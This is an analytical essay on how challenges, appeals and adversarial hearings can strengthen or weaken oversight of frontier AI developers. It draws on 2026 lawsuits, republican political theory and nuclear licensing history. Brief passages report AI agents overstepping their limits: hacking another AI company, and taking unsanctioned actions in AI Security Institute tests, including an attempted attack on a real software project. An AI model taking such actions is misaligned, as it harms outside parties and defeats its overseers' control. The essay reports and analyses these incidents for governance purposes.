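# Contestation and adversarial review in the oversight of frontier AI developers

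## What contestation means and who oversees frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Contestation means challenging a decision or a use of power before someone who must respond with reasons. People affected by a model may want to challenge its developer, rival experts may dispute the developer's safety claims, and the developer may want to fight a regulator's order. A right to bring such challenges could strengthen oversight, or it could destabilise oversight by making it slower, more expensive and easier to obstruct.

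In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, the Australian legal scholars Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue for rights to contest decisions about AI. They observe that AI companies and governments all claim to serve the public interest but nobody agrees on what that requires, so it matters who decides and how others can dispute the decision. They call a system of governance contestable if it both permits challenges and responds to them. They expect contestability to help correct decisions and to deter bad ones, because people in power who expect a challenge have a reason to stay responsive. But they also acknowledge that dividing power slows decisions, whereas a centralised structure can move fast. They argue from democratic theory and examples and do not measure either effect, so the size of the benefit and of the delay remains unknown.

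### Five forms of challenge

A public complaint is a report of wrongdoing that anyone, or nearly anyone, may file. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission announced an online tool that lets any person or company report suspected breaches by the AI providers that its AI Office supervises. The complainant starts the process but often has little say in what happens next.

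An appeal is a request for a second decision-maker to review the first one's decision. In some jurisdictions, for instance, users can appeal a platform's removal of their posts to an outside arbitration body. Such procedures mostly serve individuals, as Cohen and Suzor point out, so a harm spread thinly over many people may have no obvious appellant.

In an adversarial hearing, each side presents its own evidence and challenges the other's before someone independent of both. American nuclear licensing works partly this way. Opponents of a reactor can join the case as intervenors, outside parties with the right to argue and submit evidence.

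Opposed expert review assigns specialists to find flaws in a technical claim. AI companies' use of "red teams" to attack a model before its release is a familiar example, but a weak one when the company picks the attackers and decides what they may attack.

Dissent inside an institution is a member's disagreement that the other members cannot simply ignore. Cohen and Suzor give an example from the pharmaceutical industry, where a production manager who wants to overrule a quality controller's adverse findings may need the chief executive to sign the decision personally.

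Consultation can look much like any of these, except that nobody owes the participants an answer. In 2023 Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for the "constitution" of its model Claude, the written principles meant to guide the model's behaviour. Cohen and Suzor argue that in exercises of this kind the company chooses the questions and keeps the right to judge which recommendations are feasible. Public comment on draft American regulations falls between consultation and contestation. The agency invites anyone to write in, but a court can set aside the final rule if the agency ignored a significant objection.

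Voting also differs from contestation in that it counts preferences regardless of the reasons for them, so the smaller side loses however good its reasons are. Cohen and Suzor, drawing on the republican philosopher Philip Pettit, note that a threat to an interest everyone shares, such as freedom from harassment, may affect only one small group, which may then never win a majority. Quadratic voting, which gives weight to how strongly people feel, does not solve this, because a majority that strongly opposes the group's claim still wins. A right to challenge helps such a group because one good objection can succeed without majority support.

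### Who oversees the developers in late 2026

State attorneys general, the chief law officers of the American states, sue developers under state law. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of misleading parents about the safety of its chatbot ChatGPT, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over an incident in which the company's models hacked another AI company, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

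The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices unfair or deceptive business practices, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and disclosed the investigation on 30 September. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that it also covers METR, an independent research group that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to analyse safety incidents with their AI agents. The agency is therefore investigating a reviewer along with the companies it reviewed. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that an agency can issue without going to a judge first. A spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

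In each demand, which runs to about 50 pages, the FTC asks for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By 4 November, the FTC had brought no case against either company and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The probe can still harm a company before any finding, and Anthropic warned prospective investors that it could lead to significant costs and to changes in how the company designs its models.

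The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has enforced the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models since 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Courts decide the cases that these bodies bring, and also the cases that companies bring against governments. They cannot open a case themselves.

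Testing institutes examine models and publish findings that others can act on, but they have no power to order changes themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, including an attempted attack on a real software project. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, attributes 17 of the 19 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

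Hired auditors are due to start overseeing some frontier AI developers too. Six companies agreed with the White House to each hire one by 31 December 2026, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Company boards are the overseers closest to the decisions. Under the same agreement, an independent committee of each board is to meet by 31 January 2027 to review the company's compliance.

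People disagree about which of these bodies should have the main responsibility for oversight. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals by who would govern under each. OpenAI's 2023 proposal gave most of the tasks to its own teams, with outside testers for some. A proposal from the same year by three civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, relied on federal agencies, Congress, and independent auditors with full access to a company's data.

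### What would count as strengthening, and as destabilising

A challenge strengthens oversight if it corrects an error that would otherwise have stood. Cohen and Suzor's best example is robodebt, an Australian government scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients. Direct complaints, press coverage prompted by a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission together exposed it. The case is good evidence that several channels can add to one another, but it doesn't establish how much each contributed. In other cases, counting reversals would not show whether challenges corrected errors, since an appeal body can replace a right decision with a wrong one. Somebody has to compare the outcome with what people learned later.

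Resistance to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, also counts as strengthening oversight. An outsider with a right to challenge can make the regulator act on a matter it would rather ignore, or at least explain why it won't. This resistance is hard to observe, because a captured regulator and an honest one that investigated and found nothing can both stay silent. Being allowed to participate also doesn't guarantee influence. Cohen and Suzor note that established firms have long dominated the bodies that write technical standards, and that civil society groups struggle to shape the rules there.

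Another question is whether the losers accept the decision. For example, in November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI removed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, without giving staff and investors clear reasons. Staff threatened to resign, investors pressed for Altman's return, and the board gave way. Cohen and Suzor think the missing reasons made the decision look arbitrary. That seems right, but better reasons might not have satisfied people with so much money at stake.

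The most obvious drawback of contestation is delay, which matters more here than in most industries. Narayanan and colleagues observe that companies release new AI capabilities faster than policymakers can react. But delay can favour either party, since a model stays in use if a challenge suspends a regulator's order, while the company has to wait if the challenge suspends a release. The length of a delay therefore means little without knowing what happened during it. The resources used in a challenge are a more straightforward measure of its burden, and they include the time of scarce technical staff, who cannot test models while they are preparing evidence for a lawsuit.

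Supporters of contestation should worry most about obstruction by the best-funded party, because contestation rights help whoever can pay to use them. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. No complainant, and probably no state agency, can match that funding in a long case.

The current suits against OpenAI also risk contradictory rulings. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) point out in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that each of the eight attorneys general filed in their own state's court. One judge could find ChatGPT's design deceptive while another finds it lawful, and OpenAI would then have to build different products for different states or follow the strictest ruling nationwide. But eight courts looking separately may also catch something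 that one would miss.

### Five points for comparing cases

Cases as far apart as a reactor licence and a chatbot lawsuit become comparable if one puts the same five questions to each.

To bring a challenge in court, a plaintiff needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular challenge. Under the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife, American federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can redress. Cohen and Suzor observe that such rules make it harder to sue to prevent harms that are still hypothetical, as many of the harms people fear from frontier AI are. They doubt that looser standing rules would achieve much alone, because a court also needs some legal limit on the developer's conduct to enforce.

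Challengers differ in what evidence they can see. An agency with subpoena power can demand internal records, while an ordinary complainant has only what the company has published. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found systemic opacity in key areas of the industry and recommended protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators. Even formal powers can fall short. California's attorney general, for example, accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

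The person or body deciding a challenge may be a judge, a regulator, or a committee of the challenged company's own board. Their independence is a matter of degree. In September, while the FTC's investigation was still open, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions and not acting on their own, Infobae reports. If a public body made the decision, a challenger can often seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the body acted lawfully by keeping within its powers, following the required procedure and giving adequate reasons. The court does not ask whether it would have made the same choice. Judicial review generally does not cover a private company's decision to release a model, so someone who objects to the release needs another legal ground, such as a consumer protection statute.

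**What happens meanwhile?** A lawsuit can last for years, and by default the conduct in dispute carries on. A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops conduct while the case is being decided. In 1986 the American judge Richard Posner wrote the underlying balance as a formula, under which a court should grant the injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the court grants it. A plaintiff with a 30 per cent chance of winning would get the order only if Hp were more than about 2.3 times Hd. Under this formula, a large enough harm could outweigh a weak case. In 2008, however, the Supreme Court held in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible.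 A challenger who fears an improbable disaster is therefore at a disadvantage in federal court, however large the disaster would be.

The remedy in a successful judicial review is often just to send the decision back to the body that made it, which may reach the same result with better reasons. A suit against a company can end in a financial penalty or an order to change its conduct. TheWrap reports that all eight states suing OpenAI want penalties and changes to its safety practices, and that Arkansas also wants limits on advanced AI testing and on the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has further safeguards.

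## The republican argument for a right to challenge power

The fullest philosophical case for a right to challenge power comes from republicanism, a tradition that began in ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American Republican Party. Republicans hold that a free person does not live at anyone else's mercy. Philip Pettit revived the idea in *Republicanism* (1997) and built a theory of democracy on it in *On the People's Terms* (2012). Several recent authors have applied his work to AI companies.

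### Freedom as non-domination

Pettit argues that people can be unfree even when no one interferes with them. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes his 1996 definition, by which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is able to make. A kindly slave master therefore dominates just as a cruel one does. He never interferes, but he could tomorrow. The slave knows this, so he watches what he says and keeps the master in a good mood. Pettit uses this case against Isaiah Berlin's account of liberty, which he set out to replace. Berlin thought people are unfree to the extent that others obstruct them, so by his measure the slave is free in everything he does.

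Defenders of Berlin's view, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that it already explains why the slave is less free. The master might interfere with some of the slave's options, and the more likely he is to do so, the less free the slave is. Pettit answers that the slave could then make himself freer by flattering the master, since flattery makes interference less likely, and that nobody would call this liberation. His answer is persuasive about the slave's status. It is less helpful in deciding how much to spend on removing a power that its holder will very probably never misuse, a decision that often comes up in overseeing AI companies.

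Some interference leaves people free, as in Pettit's example, which Hamilton repeats, of an alcoholic who thanks a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. In *Republicanism*, Pettit held that interference does not dominate a person if something forces the interferer to track that person's interests and ideas. By 2012 he preferred to say that the person must control the interference, as the alcoholic does if he asked for the lock and can end the arrangement. A developer that trains good values into its models fails both tests if it could change those values without answering to anyone.

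Pettit calls the two main sources of domination dominium and imperium. Dominium is private power, such as an employer's power over a worker who has nowhere else to go. Imperium is the power of a state over the people it governs. Law is the main protection against dominium, but a state strong enough to restrain large companies is also strong enough to dominate everyone, including those companies. Pettit argues that state coercion does not dominate people who share equally in controlling its direction.

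### Citizens as editors

Elections supply some of that control. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit argues that elections help stop governments from overlooking policies that public reasons support, because rival candidates gain by finding such policies. He uses "public reasons" to mean considerations that everyone in a society accepts as relevant to a public decision. These include general prosperity and the complaint that a measure will make life difficult for poor people or those in rural areas, but not a company's wish for an advantage over its competitors.

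Elections are much worse at stopping policies that public reasons do not support. A majority may vote for its own interest, or insiders with office, connections or money may work their interests into policy where voters can't see them. Pettit therefore wants citizens to act as editors of the laws their representatives write. A newspaper editor can reject or amend an article. Writers who expect her to object also censor themselves, and even when she changes nothing she shares responsibility for the article, because she could have stopped it. If a right to challenge gives citizens all these kinds of control, as Pettit argues, the number of successful challenges is a poor measure of its value. When nobody appeals, it may be because the threat of an appeal keeps officials honest, or because nobody can afford one.

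*Republicanism* sets three conditions for a working right to challenge power. Challengers need a basis for their objection, so the decision-maker must have given reasons that are open to dispute. If a decision is just a bargain between interests, the losers can only complain that they were weaker. Challengers also need a channel for objecting that is open to everyone the decision affects. Finally, they need a forum that will hear the objection properly and respond to it. Pettit insists that this forum be separate from the politicians who made the decision, because otherwise it would not really test the decision and challengers would not trust it.

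Challengers will often lose even when the forum is good. In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit suggests that a loser should be able to regard the result as tough luck and not as the work of a hostile will. A family that ends up living beside a new airport could see the decision that way if the planners applied the same criteria to every site and answered the family's objections. Pettit says much less about what should happen to the airport while the family's case is pending. This gap is serious for AI because a developer can release a model and replace it before a forum has decided anything.

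### Tripartism

Regulators can fail citizens too. The American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, also writing in the republican tradition, addressed this problem in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argue that regulators do best by starting with persuasion and escalating to punishment if a firm does not cooperate. But the friendly, repeated dealings that build cooperation also make capture and corruption more likely. The usual protections against capture include rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion. Ayres and Braithwaite had pointed out in *Tripartism* (1991) that these protections also make cooperation harder.

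Their alternative, tripartism, adds a public-interest group as a third party. The group sees all the information that the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

The table below shows the mechanism with invented numbers. The firm either complies with the rules or evades them, and the regulator is either lenient or strict. Each cell gives the firm's payoff first and the regulator's second.

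| Choices | Before capture | After capture | With an informed group that can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm complies, regulator is lenient | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Firm complies, regulator is strict | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Firm evades, regulator is strict | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Firm evades, regulator is lenient | 4, 1 | 3.5, 2.5 | 2, 1.5 |

Before the regulator is captured, it and the firm face a prisoner's dilemma. If they met only once, the firm would do better by evading the rules whether the regulator was strict or lenient, and the regulator would do better by being strict whether the firm complied or not. Each would get a payoff of 2, although both would get 3 if the firm complied and the regulator was lenient. Because they meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for not cooperating, which can keep both payoffs at 3 if both care enough about future rounds.

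Now suppose the firm spends 0.5 on winning the goodwill of the regulator's officials, perhaps by hinting at future jobs, and that this is worth 1.5 to officials who overlook its evasion. The regulator now gets 2.5 from leniency towards an evading firm and only 2 from strictness, so its threat to punish is no longer credible. The firm gets 3.5, more than it got by complying. Neither has a reason to change its strategy, and the harm falls on the public, whose payoff is not in the table.

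With tripartism, the group sues whenever it sees the regulator tolerate evasion. If the group has an even chance of winning a penalty of 3, the firm loses 1.5 on average and does better by complying. If exposure lowers the regulator's payoff by 1, the regulator also does better by being strict than by covering up. The group needs the information as much as the right to sue. If it relied on what the firm published, and so noticed only one evasion in five, the firm would lose just 0.3 on average and still get 3.2 from evading.

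With the same numbers, the arrangement fails if the group also sues firms that comply and this lowers each one's payoff by 1.5. Compliance then yields only 1.5, and the firm would rather evade. Ayres and Braithwaite do not want to eliminate the firm's influence, and they argue that some capture improves welfare. For example, a firm might persuade a regulator to drop a demand that is expensive to meet and protects hardly anyone.

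A public-interest group can also be captured, so Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for its place. They borrow the idea from the economics of contestable markets, in which a monopolist keeps its prices down because another firm could enter. A group that made a corrupt deal would risk exposure by a competitor that wanted its seat. In later work, Braithwaite imagined guardians in a circle, each watching others, so that the system needs no final guardian. Cohen and Suzor quote his 1997 description of "many semi-autonomous powers recursively checking one another".

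Competition of this kind needs several capable groups. An environmental group may have plenty of rivals, but few organisations outside the companies can test a frontier model, and some of those depend on the companies for access. A more general objection comes from *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, which argues that Ayres and Braithwaite take too little account of the subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence. That worry is reasonable, since studies of American rulemaking have found that businesses use their participation rights far more than public-interest groups do. The reply is that the regulator and the firm already negotiate without the public. Braithwaite argues on his website, in *Responsive regulation*, that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". This is too strong, since some regulators resist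 capture for decades, but a biased third party may still be better than none if it can expose a concealed deal.

### Objections from democratic theory

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks that courts take decisions away from citizens who have an equal right to make them. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he considers a society that has a well-functioning legislature and whose members disagree in good faith about what rights people have. Someone has to settle the disagreement, and an elected legislature does so in a way that gives each citizen's opinion roughly equal weight. A constitutional court also decides by majority vote, but only the judges vote. Waldron sees no good reason to expect better answers from them.

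Waldron limits this argument to courts that strike down legislation and leaves aside their review of executive action. Most disputes over frontier AI concern an agency's order or a company's own decision, such as a model release, and challenging these does not override anybody's vote. The objection does apply when a developer asks a court to strike down an AI statute as unconstitutional, because the company would then be using a right to challenge to defeat what elected representatives decided. Pettit gives a broader reply in *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025), where he points out that people began to use the word "democracy" for elections alone only in the mid-19th century, and that the Greek original meant a system in which citizens have a good deal of equal power. This history doesn't settle whether a court or a parliament should have the last word.

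Richard Bellamy, also a republican, criticises the link between republican politics and judicial review in *Political Constitutionalism* (2007). He argues that separating powers removes people's incentive to consider each other's interests. Parties that need each other's votes have to listen to each other, but people can win in court without persuading their fellow citizens. This is a real drawback, but electoral bargaining does little for the small groups that majority voting already leaves exposed, since no party needs their votes. A legislature can also limit the problem by keeping the power to amend a statute after a court has interpreted it, so that challengers who win in court still have to defend their victory in politics.

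John McCormick, a scholar of Machiavelli, accepts that citizens need ways to resist the powerful but distrusts the forums Pettit would give them, because judges and expert commissioners mostly come from the elites against whom ordinary people need protection. In Rome, the common people had their own tribunes, an office closed to patricians. McCormick's *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011) proposes a modern version for the United States, made up of 51 citizens chosen by a lottery that excludes the wealthy and the politically powerful. Each year they could veto one federal statute, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision. White (2014) also wants republican institutions to counter oligarchy, which he considers a constant risk in capitalist societies.

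Pettit can accept much of this, because McCormick's tribunate is itself a body for challenging decisions. They disagree about who should sit in the forum. Pettit (2024) admires Rome for its many centres of power, which let ordinary people set some officials against others. He also recommends deliberative polls, in which about 300 randomly chosen people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their opinions, but these only advise the government, whereas McCormick would give his citizens a veto. McCormick's objection is a particular problem for AI oversight, because many of the people who can judge a developer's safety tests have worked for a developer or hope to. Random selection would solve that problem, but laypeople would then have to decide between experts whose work they cannot check.

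Nadia Urbinati thinks Pettit takes the politics out of contestation. In *Unpolitical Democracy* (2010), she argues that he and other theorists take the impartial tribunal as their model of good judgment and treat partisan disagreement as a defect. She sees partisanship as the normal way for equal citizens to dispute what their society should do. Her objection applies to *Depoliticizing Democracy*, where Pettit proposes moving criminal sentencing policy to a commission at arm's length from parliament, because a politician can always exploit a horrific crime by someone who received a light sentence. His example is the 1988 American presidential campaign, in which George Bush used a crime by the furloughed prisoner Willie Horton against Michael Dukakis. Pettit would also have independent bodies advise on whether to legalise prostitution or drugs.

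He replies that parliament would keep ultimate control of these commissions, as it does of the commissions that draw electoral boundaries. Boundaries are his best case, because politicians have an obvious personal interest in where the lines go. Prostitution is a weaker case, because citizens may disagree about how much a policy's results should count even after a commission finds out which policy reduces disease and violence, and the commission's members have no special authority to settle that disagreement. AI oversight needs the same distinction. An independent panel is well placed to decide whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but how much of that risk a country should accept in return for the model's benefits is a political question.

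Cohen and Suzor agree with Urbinati that activists have reason to be wary of official procedures that neutralise opposition, and they do not want all protest to go through such procedures. But they add that without an established route, groups must spend more time and money just to get a hearing. Formal channels are therefore worth having as long as people remain free to campaign outside them.

A more practical objection is that many rights to challenge amount to many vetoes. Suppose ten bodies can each block a decision, and each independently blocks one in ten sound decisions and one in five bad ones. Together they would block about 65 per cent of the sound decisions and 89 per cent of the bad ones. Ten vetoes would make sense for decisions that could cause a catastrophe, but they would leave an agency that has to make hundreds of routine decisions unable to do its job.

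Pettit answers that a right to challenge lets the challenger demand a hearing and reasons but leaves the decision to someone else, so it is not a veto. In the example, if the ten bodies could only send a sound decision back for reconsideration, it would usually survive, though late. He also wants to prevent many disputes from arising. Newspapers give their writers guidelines so that editors need not fight over every article, and governments can similarly reduce challenges with constitutional limits, early consultation and independent appointees. This reply is convincing about outright blockage but less so about delay, because consultation also takes time. Pettit also assumes that challengers want a decision on the merits, but a company that profits from delay may be content to lose in the end.

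### Applying the theory to AI companies

Pettit wrote mainly about governments, so anyone who applies his theory to AI companies has to find substitutes for parliaments, courts and freedom-of-information laws. Cohen and Suzor propose three requirements for public contestability: people must be able to organise, power must be divided, and the public must have information that the company does not control.

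Most appeals procedures focus on individuals, and organising makes up for this. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, organised through Turkopticon, a website where they review the people who post the tasks. Cohen and Suzor also want legal routes for groups. One possibility is a data cooperative, which would negotiate with developers over the use of its members' data. If such an intermediary failed to enforce its contract with a developer, the people whose data was at stake could enforce it themselves.

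Dividing power requires people inside or near the company who can resist its executives. Many early attempts at this failed. Google dismantled its AI ethics board after employees objected to some of the members, and most of the ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, resigned over the company's plans for drones armed with tasers. Cohen and Suzor conclude that internal overseers need protection from arbitrary dismissal. They suggest that a statute could create the positions, or that shareholders or an independent committee could appoint the overseers. These measures would help, but protection from dismissal is of little use to an ethics board whose company never consults it, and the Axon members resigned because they were not consulted.

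Cohen and Suzor point out that a company can steer scrutiny by choosing what to disclose. There is evidence that the design of social media companies' political ad archives influenced what journalists covered during elections. They therefore recommend public reporting of AI incidents, regular rotation of auditors, and a right to request information from companies, similar to the public's right to government documents. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a conditional right to data from large platforms.

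Hamilton uses the theory to explain what is wrong with the power of technology companies. Most of his evidence comes from advertising and social media, but one case involves a frontier AI developer, OpenAI, which cut off Victor Miller's access to ChatGPT when he used it to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. Hamilton concedes that the decision may have been reasonable, but he objects that a private company removed a potential candidate from a ballot while voters had little means of holding it to account.

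Other examples stretch the theory further. Hamilton sees domination even when a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. By that standard, almost anyone who could embarrass us dominates us. Pettit's later book *On the People's Terms* is more restrictive. It focuses on people's basic liberties, which clearly include standing for office but not keeping an engagement ring secret. He has since written that *Republicanism* perhaps gave too large a role to choice.

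Hamilton argues that users cannot fully escape this power by leaving, because avoiding the large platforms now means giving up much of the internet, even for work, and people who leave still live under politicians whose election the platforms influenced. He also discusses Sparks and Jayaram, two philosophers who argue that automated decisions could reduce domination because an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves less to an official's discretion. They accept that this works only if citizens can challenge the results, since otherwise the algorithm just carries out the will of whoever built it. That condition is hard to meet with a frontier model, because outsiders often cannot tell which of its behaviours the developer intended.

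Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, examines whether people accept AI companies' power. He defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among people subject to a power that its holder exercises it rightfully. Regulation can encourage this belief, he argues, by having institutions the public already recognises make the rules, by explaining the rules in familiar terms, and by giving people a "credible second look" at decisions. The second look requires an easy way to file a challenge, an impartial reviewer with guaranteed access to the relevant records, and a remedy that can correct the outcome. He adds practical details that Pettit leaves out, such as published deadlines for the reviewer and a rule that a company's silence does not count as a refusal.

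However, people can accept how they are governed without being free. Abiri cites survey research in China which found that legal form alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made people regard government policies as more legitimate. This was true even of online censorship, although fair and respectful treatment had a larger effect. By Pettit's standard those respondents were no freer, just as a contented slave is no freer than a resentful one. An AI company could likewise run an appeals process that pleases its users but never changes a decision, and Abiri warns against such theatrical appeals. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, publishes reasoned opinions, but he notes that dependence on Meta can limit its access to data and its influence on what the company does next. Surveys of public trust therefore can't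 show whether a right to challenge AI companies is working. Testing that requires checking whether challengers sometimes win and whether the company then changes its conduct.

A developer that dominates others can also be dominated itself. Hamilton describes how Elon Musk complied with demands from Turkey's leaders to censor posts on X before an important election. X had dominium over its Turkish users, and the Turkish state had imperium over X, so the users were exposed to both. If X could have challenged the demands before an independent court, its users might have benefited too. Users might also benefit when an AI developer resists its own government, as Anthropic has in its dispute with the Pentagon.

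Pettit's theory nevertheless gives companies a weaker claim than people. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Christian List argue that corporations are agents with purposes of their own, but that their rights should depend on the interests of individuals. On this view, a developer's right to appeal is justified because it protects people and disciplines the state. But a developer has good reason to fight an order that costs it money and little reason to fight one that harms only its users. If the developer alone can appeal a regulator's decision, the appeal limits imperium but not dominium. Many legal systems come close to this, since the company that receives an order can usually challenge it, while people who consider the order too weak must first prove that they have standing.

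## Contested hearings in American nuclear licensing

Under American nuclear law, people who think a regulator is too lenient can challenge it before a reactor starts up. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets anyone whose interests a licence may affect ask for a hearing. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also promoted nuclear power, ran these hearings until Congress broke it up and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975. The hearings are among the longest-running examples of adversarial review of a technical subject, and critics have blamed them for delays since the early 1970s.

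### How a contested hearing works

An opponent files a petition soon after the NRC announces an application. The petition has to establish standing, which the NRC normally presumes for anyone living within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor. The harder requirement is at least one admissible contention, a specific claim that the application fails to meet a legal requirement. The petitioner must support the claim with facts or expert opinion and show a genuine dispute with the applicant over something the NRC has to decide. A bare claim that the evacuation plan is unsafe would fail, but a petitioner might succeed by arguing that the plan assumes a road will clear in two hours when the county's traffic study gives five. Petitioners need a special waiver to challenge the NRC's regulations themselves, so they have little means of contesting a reactor that satisfies an inadequate rule.

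Many claims fail these tests. In a 1971 licensing case, opponents raised 31 radiological and safety contentions. The licensing board rejected 17, the opponents waived three, and the board set one for hearing. It treated the other ten as attacks on the AEC's rules for emergency cooling and reserved them for the commissioners.

A typical board has one lawyer and two technical experts. The NRC employs them, but they work separately from the staff who review applications. Once a board admits a contention, the parties must disclose documents relevant to it. Board members usually question the witnesses themselves, and the parties can suggest questions. The losing side can appeal to the NRC's commissioners, whom the president appoints, and then to a federal court of appeals. An appeal does not normally delay the licence, because a board's decision takes effect immediately by default, as the NRC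 explains in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026).

The law requires a hearing for some licences even if nobody objects. The commissioners have used these mandatory hearings to check their staff's work, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026).

There seems to be no official count of how often an admitted contention changes a licence. A simple count would be misleading anyway, because applicants often fix a defect before the board rules, and the contention then lapses. Outright refusals are rare. In January 1984 a board refused an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois, the first refusal of its kind, because it lacked confidence in the contractors' quality checks. An appeal board reopened the case, and Byron had its licence before the end of the year. In 2012 another board found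 a proposed third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland ineligible for a licence because a French company owned the applicant, and the reactor was never built.

### The core cooling hearings of 1972 and 1973

In a water-cooled reactor, a broken pipe could drain the core. The chain reaction would stop, but the fuel's radioactivity would keep producing heat and could melt the fuel unless an emergency system flooded the core within a minute or so. The AEC's confidence in these systems rested mostly on simplified computer calculations. In late 1970 its Idaho testing station tested a small model of such a system, and escaping steam carried the emergency water out through the break. The model was too crude to prove that real systems would fail, but the result contradicted the computer predictions.

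An AEC task force quickly wrote interim acceptance criteria, which the commissioners adopted on 29 June 1971. To get a licence, a company had to show by calculation that the metal cladding around its fuel would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) in such an accident. Every reactor then operating or awaiting a licence could meet the criteria, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a reposted account from the 1970s that favours the AEC's opponents.

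Those opponents included the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had intervened against the Pilgrim reactor near Boston. Its leading figures on this issue were Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, neither of whom was a reactor engineer. They found that the AEC's calculations assumed fuel rods would keep their shape, but in tests at the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted limit. The AEC had cancelled funding for those tests in June 1971.

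Opponents were raising the issue at one reactor after another. On 26 November 1971 the AEC announced a single national hearing on the criteria. In December the board for the Indian Point 2 reactor, north of New York City, told the AEC that it had serious questions about whether the criteria were valid.

The national hearing was a rulemaking, meant to produce one rule for all reactors, but the AEC added cross-examination. Sixty citizens' groups took part as the Consolidated National Intervenors (Ford and Kendall, 1974). They faced the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities and the AEC's regulatory staff. AEC employees made up the hearing board, and the commissioners would make the final decision. The intervenors could not subpoena documents or witnesses, but after they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the AEC released most of the internal memos they had asked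 for.

Critics of the criteria within the AEC wrote some of the memos. Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that analysed how safety systems perform, and his deputy Robert Colmar had warned the task force that the computer programs were not reliable enough to support licensing decisions. On the witness stand, Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". The intervenors' lawyer, Myron Cherry, asked whether any task force member could not personally support its official testimony, and Norman Lauben raised his hand. He explained that a cooling system that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown if one variable were 20 per cent lower, a difference that other witnesses put within measurement error. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed but conceded under questioning that Lauben understood that area better than he did.

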